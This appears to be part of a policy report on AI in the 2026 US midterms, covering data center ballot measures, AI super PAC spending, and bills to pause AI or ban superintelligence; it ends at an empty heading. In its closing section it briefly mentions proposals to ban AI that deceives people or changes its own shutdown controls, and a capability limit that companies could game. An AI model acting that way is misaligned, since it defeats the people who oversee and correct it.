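Few Americans had heard of a data center two years before the midterms, writes the Associated Press reporter Marc Levy in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026). Levy reports that five technology companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in American data centers in 2026 alone. They needed very large sites, so they looked further into rural areas, where conservative ranchers and farmers ended up on the same side as environmental groups.

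Electricity was the most common complaint. Utilities recover the cost of new power plants and lines from their customers, so residents feared paying for equipment that mainly served a data center. In Georgia, anger over bills helped Democrats win two of the five seats on the state's utility commission in 2025 special elections. Republicans had controlled the commission for decades. In November 2026, Democrats won a third seat, which gave them a majority, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

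In dry regions people worried more about water, which many data centers use for cooling. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it. A Republican candidate for the county commission, a water lawyer from a farming family, said that farmers feared for their water rights. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat in 40 years to be elected Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory (Altoona Mirror's *AI data centers took beating in midterm elections* (2026)).

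Neighbors also complain about noise from cooling systems and backup generators. In the Massachusetts survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm when explaining their opposition in their own words, and 15% mentioned their quality of life.

Jobs are the industry's best argument for data centers, but also a source of opposition. President Trump said in August that a mayor or governor should "absolutely want" a big data center because of the jobs and taxes. Opponents reply that most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. Some voters also associate data centers with AI taking jobs elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a *Newsweek* event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and was less and less under their control.

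State legislators responded first, and by May 2026 they had introduced bills in at least 11 states to ban data centers temporarily, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. After that veto, according to MultiState, communities turned to ballot measures as another way to control development.

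*Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) reports that a Wisconsin city voted to add new hurdles to data center development in the year's first vote on the issue. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed only five local measures for the whole year, in four states. By August 11, voters had decided four measures, favoring limits every time, and 41 more came to a vote on a single day in November.

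### What the ballot measures did

On November 3, voters chose the side that would limit data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures, 17 of which were full or partial bans. In the other 13 of the 40 contests, voters must have rejected proposals that would have allowed or encouraged data centers.

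| What voters did | Contests | Where, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Three in Ohio, one each in California and Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Eight in Ohio, three in Kansas, one in Maine |
| Approved another limit or a statement of opposition | 10 | A Wisconsin measure requiring votes on expensive projects |
| Rejected a proposal favorable to data centers | 13 | A Nevada proposal to allow them in the Eldorado Valley |
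| Rejected a limit | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois had seven. Many of the Ohio measures amended city charters, which work as local constitutions, so a city council can't undo them by an ordinary vote. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power. These bans allow small facilities but not the large ones used to train and run leading AI models. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

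A campaign for an Ohio constitutional amendment to set the same 25-megawatt limit statewide needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. The amendment was not among the November contests, which were all local.

In Wisconsin, voters required public approval for certain developments costing more than $450 million. The campaign began in Janesville, where a developer wanted to build an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data center campus on the site of a former General Motors plant (Ballotpedia, 2026). The project could still go ahead, but the developer would have to win a referendum.

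Voters in New Jersey and parts of Illinois answered advisory questions, which show officials what residents want but have no legal force. Maine's measure was a 180-day moratorium, which gives a town time to write permanent rules. Harwood's defeated measure would have added a review for industrial developments in general, including data centers.

Even a binding ban may change little if no company had planned to build in the town. Ruddock notes that some communities were rejecting an actual project, while others acted in advance after seeing what had happened to their neighbors.

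### Why the counts differ

The figure of 41 contests comes from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, which reports that data center opponents won all but one. Reason magazine reported that they won all but two, but it published its article the day after the election, when officials were still counting votes. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that "at least 38 jurisdictions" approved bans or restrictions. That number was also early, and it is too high for approvals alone, so it probably includes places that rejected proposals favorable to data centers.

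Reports also differ on the number of states. Gage and Trapnell count ten, and the places they and Bonatesta name cover ten states: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ruddock counts thirteen, probably including states that voted earlier in the year, since the article refers readers to Ballotpedia's list for all of 2026.

Totals also depend on what counts as a data center measure. The examples in Talking Points Memo include a Kansas ban on certain battery storage systems, which can serve data centers but have other uses. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of these votes, includes a measure only when the question itself is about data centers. Accounts also differ on how strict the measures were. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta lists three. None of these differences changes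 the main result, which is that the industry lost nearly everywhere even though companies may spend as much as they like on ballot measures.

However, residents usually organize a ballot measure where opposition is already strong, so the 40–1 record in these 41 places overstates how badly data centers would do in an average town. National polls are a better guide, and they suggest that the industry would still lose.

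### The candidates who wanted a moratorium

Several winning candidates for governor had promised to pause data center construction statewide. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott, after calling for an immediate moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine also won after calling for a pause. Two days after the election, candidates with similar positions looked likely to win in Kansas and Alaska. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, supported a moratorium in a township that was fighting a University of Michigan project.

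Other candidates criticized data centers or their tax breaks without calling for a moratorium. James Talarico, elected to the Senate from Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First expects the exemption to cost about $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." CBS News (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed a data center in their community favored Brown.

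Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. Politicians evidently believed the subject mattered. In Downs's theory, that belief is enough to change what parties promise, even if candidates misjudge how many votes they would gain.

Maine is a fairly clear example of a defeated proposal returning. Legislators passed a moratorium on data centers, the governor vetoed it, and within months voters elected a successor, Pingree, who had called for a pause. But the veto didn't create the demand for a pause, because opposition was growing in many states. Pingree might well have taken the same position if the legislature had never passed the bill. It is more certain that the bill gave legislators a text they can pass again.

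### Does this anger help AI safety policy?

One view is that data centers have given AI regulation the organized voters it lacked. More than 800 local groups are fighting data centers, according to Newsroom America's summary of an argument by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Those groups have members, meeting places and experience beating large companies. They have also shown politicians that opposing the industry can be safe. Legislators who have promised to stand up to AI companies need bills to vote for, and safety advocates have them ready.

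The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in Congress. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the House's progressive caucus, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." Shakeel Hashim of *Transformer* predicted that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027, and said Trump might even sign it.

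The other view is that people who oppose data centers want something different from AI safety and may get it without affecting frontier models. A zoning rule applies to land and buildings and doesn't require an AI developer to test a model, report an accident or let in an auditor. Newton warns that AI companies can move data centers to other states, other countries "or even into space," and that restrictions on them mostly "buy time."

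The reasons people give support this view. A company could answer most of the objections in the Massachusetts survey by paying for its own power supply, recycling its cooling water and putting up sound barriers, and still train the same model. Politicians could end a tax break and tell voters that they had dealt with AI. If opposing data centers becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may turn against all AI regulation.

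Local bans could still affect frontier AI if enough places adopted them. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) argues that the effect on AI capacity "could be substantial," since the largest proposed data centers are for training and running models. Some safety advocates would welcome any slowdown. But the amounts involved are small so far. Janesville's $8 billion project, though large by local standards, equals about 1% of what five companies expected to spend in the United States in 2026. Moratoriums in Texas and Georgia would matter much more because so many companies want to build there.

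Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about who will write the next bills. Voters have given politicians a reason to act against AI companies without telling them what to do. Newton notes that the local groups, the parents of children harmed by chatbots and the safety super PACs rarely speak to one another. Until they do, legislators can satisfy each group separately, and the easiest promise to keep is the one about land use. A good test will be whether members of Congress who campaigned against data centers sponsor frontier safety bills in 2027 more often than colleagues from the same party who ignored the subject.

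### Does policy follow public opinion?

Even a large majority may not get the policy it wants. The best-known study of this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years.

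For each proposal, Gilens and Page then estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution, whom they treated as average citizens, and among people richer than 90% of the population, whose household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also estimated the balance of opinion among 43 powerful interest groups, including business associations, unions and organizations such as AARP.

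Each of the three predicted policy fairly well on its own. But average and affluent citizens usually wanted the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78), so Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model to estimate how much each matters when the other two stay the same.

| Group | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
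| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The same shift among average citizens made practically no difference once the model accounted for the affluent and organized interests. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary people often get what they want, but mostly when one of those groups wants it too.

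They also found a strong bias toward leaving policy alone. When 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans preferred keeping AI safety rules to developing AI faster. If a specific bill had the same support, its chance of becoming law within four years would still be slightly worse than even, based on the historical record.

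Critics have mostly accepted the data and disputed the conclusion. In a 2015 reanalysis, Omar Bashir tested the method on simulated data and found that it could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. One reason is that the two groups' views are so similar that their effects are hard to separate. Bashir also noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

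In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way slightly more often, on 53% of those 185 compared with 47% for the middle class. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that because the two groups want such similar things, policy made for the affluent will usually suit the middle class as well.

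Gilens and Page reply that getting what you want is different from having influence. If average citizens win only when richer people happen to agree with them, they have no protection when the two groups disagree. They also object to counting every case in which the groups' majorities differ, since the groups barely disagree when 51% of one and 49% of the other support a policy. Gilens had earlier found that when the groups' support differed by more than ten points, policy followed the preferences of the affluent and showed no relation to those of middle-income people.

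Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy in Germany also followed the views of richer citizens more closely than those of poorer ones, and Wouter Schakel found the same in the Netherlands. Campaign money plays a much smaller part in those countries than in the United States, so donations can't be the whole explanation. Politicians are usually well-off themselves and richer people vote more, which may also contribute.

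The study's finding about interest groups has held up better than its finding about average citizens, since most of the criticism concerns the comparison between income groups. The division among interest groups over AI is therefore important. Gilens and Page's measure subtracts the groups against a proposal from those in favor, so when groups are divided, there is more room for other influences, including public opinion.

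The study also covers only national policy, and it averages well-known disputes with proposals that few people noticed. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 issues in the American states. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but it matched more often on issues that got more public attention. This fits the pattern the crypto case suggests, that the public has more say over data centers than over the details of frontier safety laws. Advocates of those laws would gain more from making voters notice them than from raising public support from 70% to 80%.

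## AI money in the November 2026 congressional elections

AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on House and Senate races in 2026, most of it before the general election. They did well in primaries and in seats where one party was almost certain to win. In close general elections, most of the Republicans they supported lost, whichever side of the AI dispute had paid for the ads. Every candidate that the AI populist groups attacked lost too. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won both chambers, so AI may have had little to do with these results.

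### How much the groups spent

Gage puts the total at $72.3 million as of November 6, using Transformer's tracker of official filings. Accelerationist groups spent $27.9 million of it, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, based on the tracker Molly White runs for her newsletter, Citation Needed.

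The smaller total probably leaves out some accelerationist money. Citation Needed had counted $24.7 million from Leading the Future's network by July, and Stan reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election. That makes nearly $35 million, about $7 million more than Gage's figure for the accelerationists. The two totals differ by about the same amount, though this may be partly coincidence, since the trackers may not include exactly the same groups. By either count, supporters of AI regulation spent more on candidates than opponents did, although about a third of the supporters' money went to Alex Bores, who lost.

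Published sums also differ for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Gage found $3.2 million of accelerationist support in official filings. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for her primary runoff and the general election. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, more than three times what any other candidate received from such groups. Sataua gives $4.8 million from two committees, American Mission (Leading the Future's Republican arm) and Building the Future (a super PAC that promotes data centers). Sataua's figure is probably the best because it covers both committees and the whole campaign.

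These sums count only direct spending on candidates. In July the groups told CNBC (2026) that they had raised more than $200 million, but most of that reported amount does not appear in either total. Some of it went to nonprofits, and some was still unspent after the election.

### Early wins in the primaries

Leading the Future started well among Republicans. Transformer reported early wins for Chris Gober in Texas's 10th district and Clay Fuller in Georgia's 14th. American Mission had spent nearly $690,000 on Fuller in the last two weeks of March. It also backed Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican nomination in North Carolina's 1st district.

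The network did less well among Democrats. In Illinois, its Democratic arm, Think Big, backed House candidates Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in that state's primaries. By July the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent about $8 million attacking Democrats, virtually all of it against Bores, and nothing attacking Republicans.

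Candidates backed by Public First's network won primaries in both parties. Rhett Marques won the Republican nomination in Alabama's 2nd district with $960,000 in support from the network. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a Democrat who received more than $1 million from groups that favor regulation, also won her primary.

### The results in November

The table lists the main contested races for which journalists published sums. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative, pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future.

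| Group | Candidate | Race | Spending | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Building the Future | Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million in support | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, 1st district | $590,000 in support | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 in support, in the primary | Lost |
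| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida, 25th district | $260,000 in support | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan, Senate | About $1 million in support | Lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | Maine, Senate | $810,000 in support | Lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | Iowa, Senate | $171,000 in support | Lost |
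| Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | Kansas, Senate | $81,000 in support | Lost |
| Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 in support, in the primary | Lost |
| Public First | Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th district | $857,000 in support | Lost |
| Public First | Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
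| Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 in support | Won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against | Lost |

Public First supported three other Democrats who won: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Two more Republicans it supported, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, lost in Texas.

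Two populist groups mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked six Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI industry employees and from teachers' and professors' unions, attacked four Republicans and one Democrat. All of these candidates lost.

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the candidate's AI backers do. Between them, Leading the Future and Public First helped 13 of the candidates named here in the general election or the primary before it. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so guessing by party alone would have been right for 12 of the 13. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks were on opposite sides, and Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one. The Democrat won there too, which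 was the result the accelerationists wanted.

If AI money backfired in any race, it was most likely South Carolina's. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. But Graham could easily have lost without the nickname. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there.

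### Did Leading the Future lose every competitive race?

Gage's guide says that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but it also lists Moskowitz's Florida race among the group's wins. Moskowitz won by 5.1 percentage points, about the same margin by which Graham (4.4 points) and Flint (5.8 points) lost, and Sataua includes the Florida race among the most competitive.

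The claim holds only if "competitive" refers to forecasts made before the election. White uses such a definition in *Election results*, counting a race as competitive if it was rated "toss-up" or "lean." Her election-night list of competitive races omits Florida's 25th district, probably because forecasters thought Moskowitz was likely to win.

Gage counts Buckhout's defeat in November against Leading the Future, but White found that the network spent its money on her race in the primary, which she won, so the ads had already served their purpose. Without her race, the network lost two close general elections and won one. It spent about $5.4 million on the two losing candidates, part of it in Graham's runoff, and about $260,000 on the winner. That is a poor return, but three races are too few to show whether its ads work.

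### Why win rates mislead

A group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to candidates who lost.

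Win rates also weight cheap and expensive races equally. In White's election-night figures, crypto and AI super PACs together got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 primaries and runoffs they had entered for those seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the money they spent on those primaries was on the winning side.

Leading the Future took the same approach with some Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the group was endorsing Representatives Ritchie Torres of New York, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Val Hoyle of Oregon. Torres, whose seat is one of the safest in the country, was the only Democrat to get more than $1 million from groups that promote AI, according to Rouhandeh.

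White thinks super PACs spend on safe seats to reward loyalty and improve their record of backing winners. The money may be useful even if it changes no election results, because members from safe seats tend to stay in Congress for a long time and donors get meetings more easily. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the AI groups' spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote," but most studies of contributions do not support that much certainty.

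A group that specializes in attacks can pick candidates who are already likely to lose. Gage gives the populists' record as 11 for 11, but Jon Husted, the Republican who lost to Sherrod Brown in Ohio, was on both groups' lists, so the 11 targets were 10 different people.

A perfect record can be weak evidence that the groups influenced the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten candidates had an 80% chance of losing even if the groups had done nothing, and that the races were independent. All ten would then lose about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each had a 90% chance of losing, all ten would lose about 35% of the time.

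The races were not independent, because a national swing hurts all of a party's candidates at once. Suppose there was an even chance of a Democratic wave, and each target had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 65% chance otherwise. Each target's overall chance of losing would still be 80%, but the chance of all ten losing would be about 31%, compared with 11% if the races were independent. Nearly all of that 31% comes from the wave scenario, where the chance of all ten losing is about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the candidates' real chances, and the calculation treats all ten alike even though one was a Democrat.

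That Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California's 34th district, is the most interesting of the ten, because a swing toward Democrats doesn't explain why he lost. His race was still too close to call the next morning, so a fairly small effect from the ads could have changed the result. Researchers could check whether the nine Republicans lost more ground than Republicans in similar districts whom the groups didn't target.

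### The retreat from contested races

The AI groups had already done their biggest spending by July, when Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested it might still be ahead. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, with $34 million still in its network's accounts. It spent mostly on safe seats and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

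According to Sledge, campaign finance and industry observers think the super PACs realized how unpopular AI had become. One observer, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Fear of a backlash could reasonably explain Leading the Future's caution, especially after the Bores race. It is a less convincing explanation for Public First, which wants rules that most voters favor. But Sledge's finding that only 5% of direct spending went to contested general elections covers both networks.

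They may also have had more ordinary reasons. A few hundred thousand dollars of ads probably has less effect in a general election than in a primary. By the fall, many Republicans were also clearly at risk of losing, and a group that expects its candidates to lose may prefer to save its money.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two big networks, Public First and Leading the Future, had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI. The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, instead made AI the subject of their ads because they wanted voters to care about it.

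Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He was in effect criticizing a campaign that his colleague Greg Brockman had helped to pay for. The group had won many of its primaries and the general election had not yet taken place, which suggests that Altman was thinking more about public hostility than about wins and losses.

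### How each side explains the results

In a statement that Gage quotes, Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares." It has more than $20 million left and donors who can easily afford to give more, so it can continue. It could fairly argue that Graham and Flint lost because they were Republicans in a terrible year for the party. But by the same reasoning, its wins in safe seats are not evidence that its ads worked.

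Its critics think the losses did lasting damage. White argues that the crypto super PACs get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, and that legislators now have less reason to be afraid. This applies even more to Leading the Future, which never had a victory as famous as Fairshake's over Brown in 2024. Merchant (2026) sees a broad revolt against the technology industry in *A generative election*, citing an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. The count is evidence that campaigns thought these ads would work, but it doesn't measure whether they did.

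Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," as Stan reports, and Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The group's success was more limited than these statements suggest, because it had set out to build support for AI safety in both parties, and Ricketts was the only Republican it supported in these races who won. For 2028, Guardrails Alliance plans to keep making AI money "politically toxic."

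After the defeat, some Republicans asked their party to change its position. Sean Spicer, President Trump's first press secretary, wrote two days after the vote that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). He wants Congress to write Trump's AI accord into law so that the party can win the issue by 2028. The accord, which technology executives signed at the White House in September, relies on company-run safeguards, external audits and oversight by the companies' boards, and it creates no regulator (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

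Spicer's proposal is close to position adoption, except that the losing party would be borrowing, selectively, from the winners. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta started the discussions that led to the accord and circulated language that ended up in it, so Republicans would be enacting rules that the industry had helped to write. Those rules would still impose legal duties, which the 2025 moratorium did not.

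### What the winners have promised

Democrats campaigned on different AI policies. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, made some of the most ambitious promises. He wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He called AI the most important issue of the election, mainly because of its effect on jobs and the cost of living. Guardrails Alliance supported him. Other Democrats concentrated on data centers. Matt Little, who ran for a House seat in Minnesota, wanted a national ban on building them and on the nondisclosure agreements that often accompany these projects.

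Two of the winning candidates Public First supported had already worked on AI legislation in their states. Wiener wrote California's AI safety bills, and Rutinel sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Both held their positions before Public First supported them, so if they sponsor similar bills in Congress, the money will have helped elect them without changing their views.

Newly elected members don't take office until January 2027, so none has yet been able to act on these promises. Some sitting members whom the networks supported have taken positions, but it is hard to trace those positions to the money. Foushee denounced federal preemption a few months after safety groups helped her win her primary, but the groups probably chose her because they already liked her views.

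The Democrats Torres, Menendez and Hoyle had all said that AI needs regulation when Leading the Future endorsed them. This fits the group's claim that it favors national rules, but it also means that these Democrats are not committed to light ones. They never had to vote on the FRONTIER Act, so Representative Lori Trahan's new version, which would let states keep stricter laws, could be the first real test of their position. If the three insist on overriding those laws too, Leading the Future's support will look like a better investment than its record in November suggests. Senators Gallego and Slotkin voted against the crypto industry's bill, which is a reason to doubt that the three will.

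As a Republican, Ricketts has more to lose by supporting strict AI rules than Wiener or Rutinel does, so his support for a frontier safety bill would be stronger evidence of Public First's influence than theirs. But Public First spent only $270,000 to help him, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, so he has no obvious reason to feel that he owes his seat to AI safety advocates.

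## Calls to pause AI or ban superintelligence

The ban on superintelligence that Abdul El-Sayed supports is probably further from becoming law than anything else the winning Democrats promised on AI. But by the end of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for rules that would slow them down, a request that in 2023 had come mostly from their critics. Advocates of a pause or a ban may have contributed to this change, as may faster AI progress, a series of security incidents and the companies' own interests.

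### What the advocates demanded

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

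The institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no time limit and does not restrict current AI systems. It also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide when to lift it. This vagueness probably helped the statement attract signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

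Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and released it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the second definition, the bill would ban a system only as capable as a person.

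The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

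The bill's broadest provision concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models now in use, because Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, but it would stop much of what the leading companies do.

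Some supporters of regulation thought this went too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

In November Casar began promoting a narrower idea when he posted "Ban RSI," referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Casar said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be a priority in the new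 Congress and might even get Republican support.

Casar had no separate text for such a ban. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A workable definition would have to distinguish AI that helps engineers write code, which the leading companies all use, from AI that runs the research itself.

Representative Ro Khanna of California had described a similar but more detailed ban in late September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves or change their own shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory.

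### What companies and other legislators proposed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for an immediate halt.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.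 Amodei still opposes a general pause.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Brockman is an unlikely person to propose this because he is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), he and Altman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

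They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower number. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could keep perplexity above the limit while making the model more capable in other ways, such as by rewarding it for completing tasks.

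Members of Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The new version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

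The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

| Date | Proposal | What it would stop | When it could go ahead |
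|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Never |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Other advanced AI development | Once a new department has written rules |
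| September 2026 | Khanna's plan | Self-improving models | With safeguards and an agency's approval |
| November 2026 | Amodei's outline | Using a much stronger model to build the next | After perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's proposal | AI beyond an agreed level of ability | Once the company shows adequate safeguards |
| Late 2026 | MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | With the government's approval |

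Like the 2023 letter, the later proposals would have companies stop until they met a condition. But the companies' own versions would stop them at fewer points and usually let them resume sooner.

### What moved the more powerful actors

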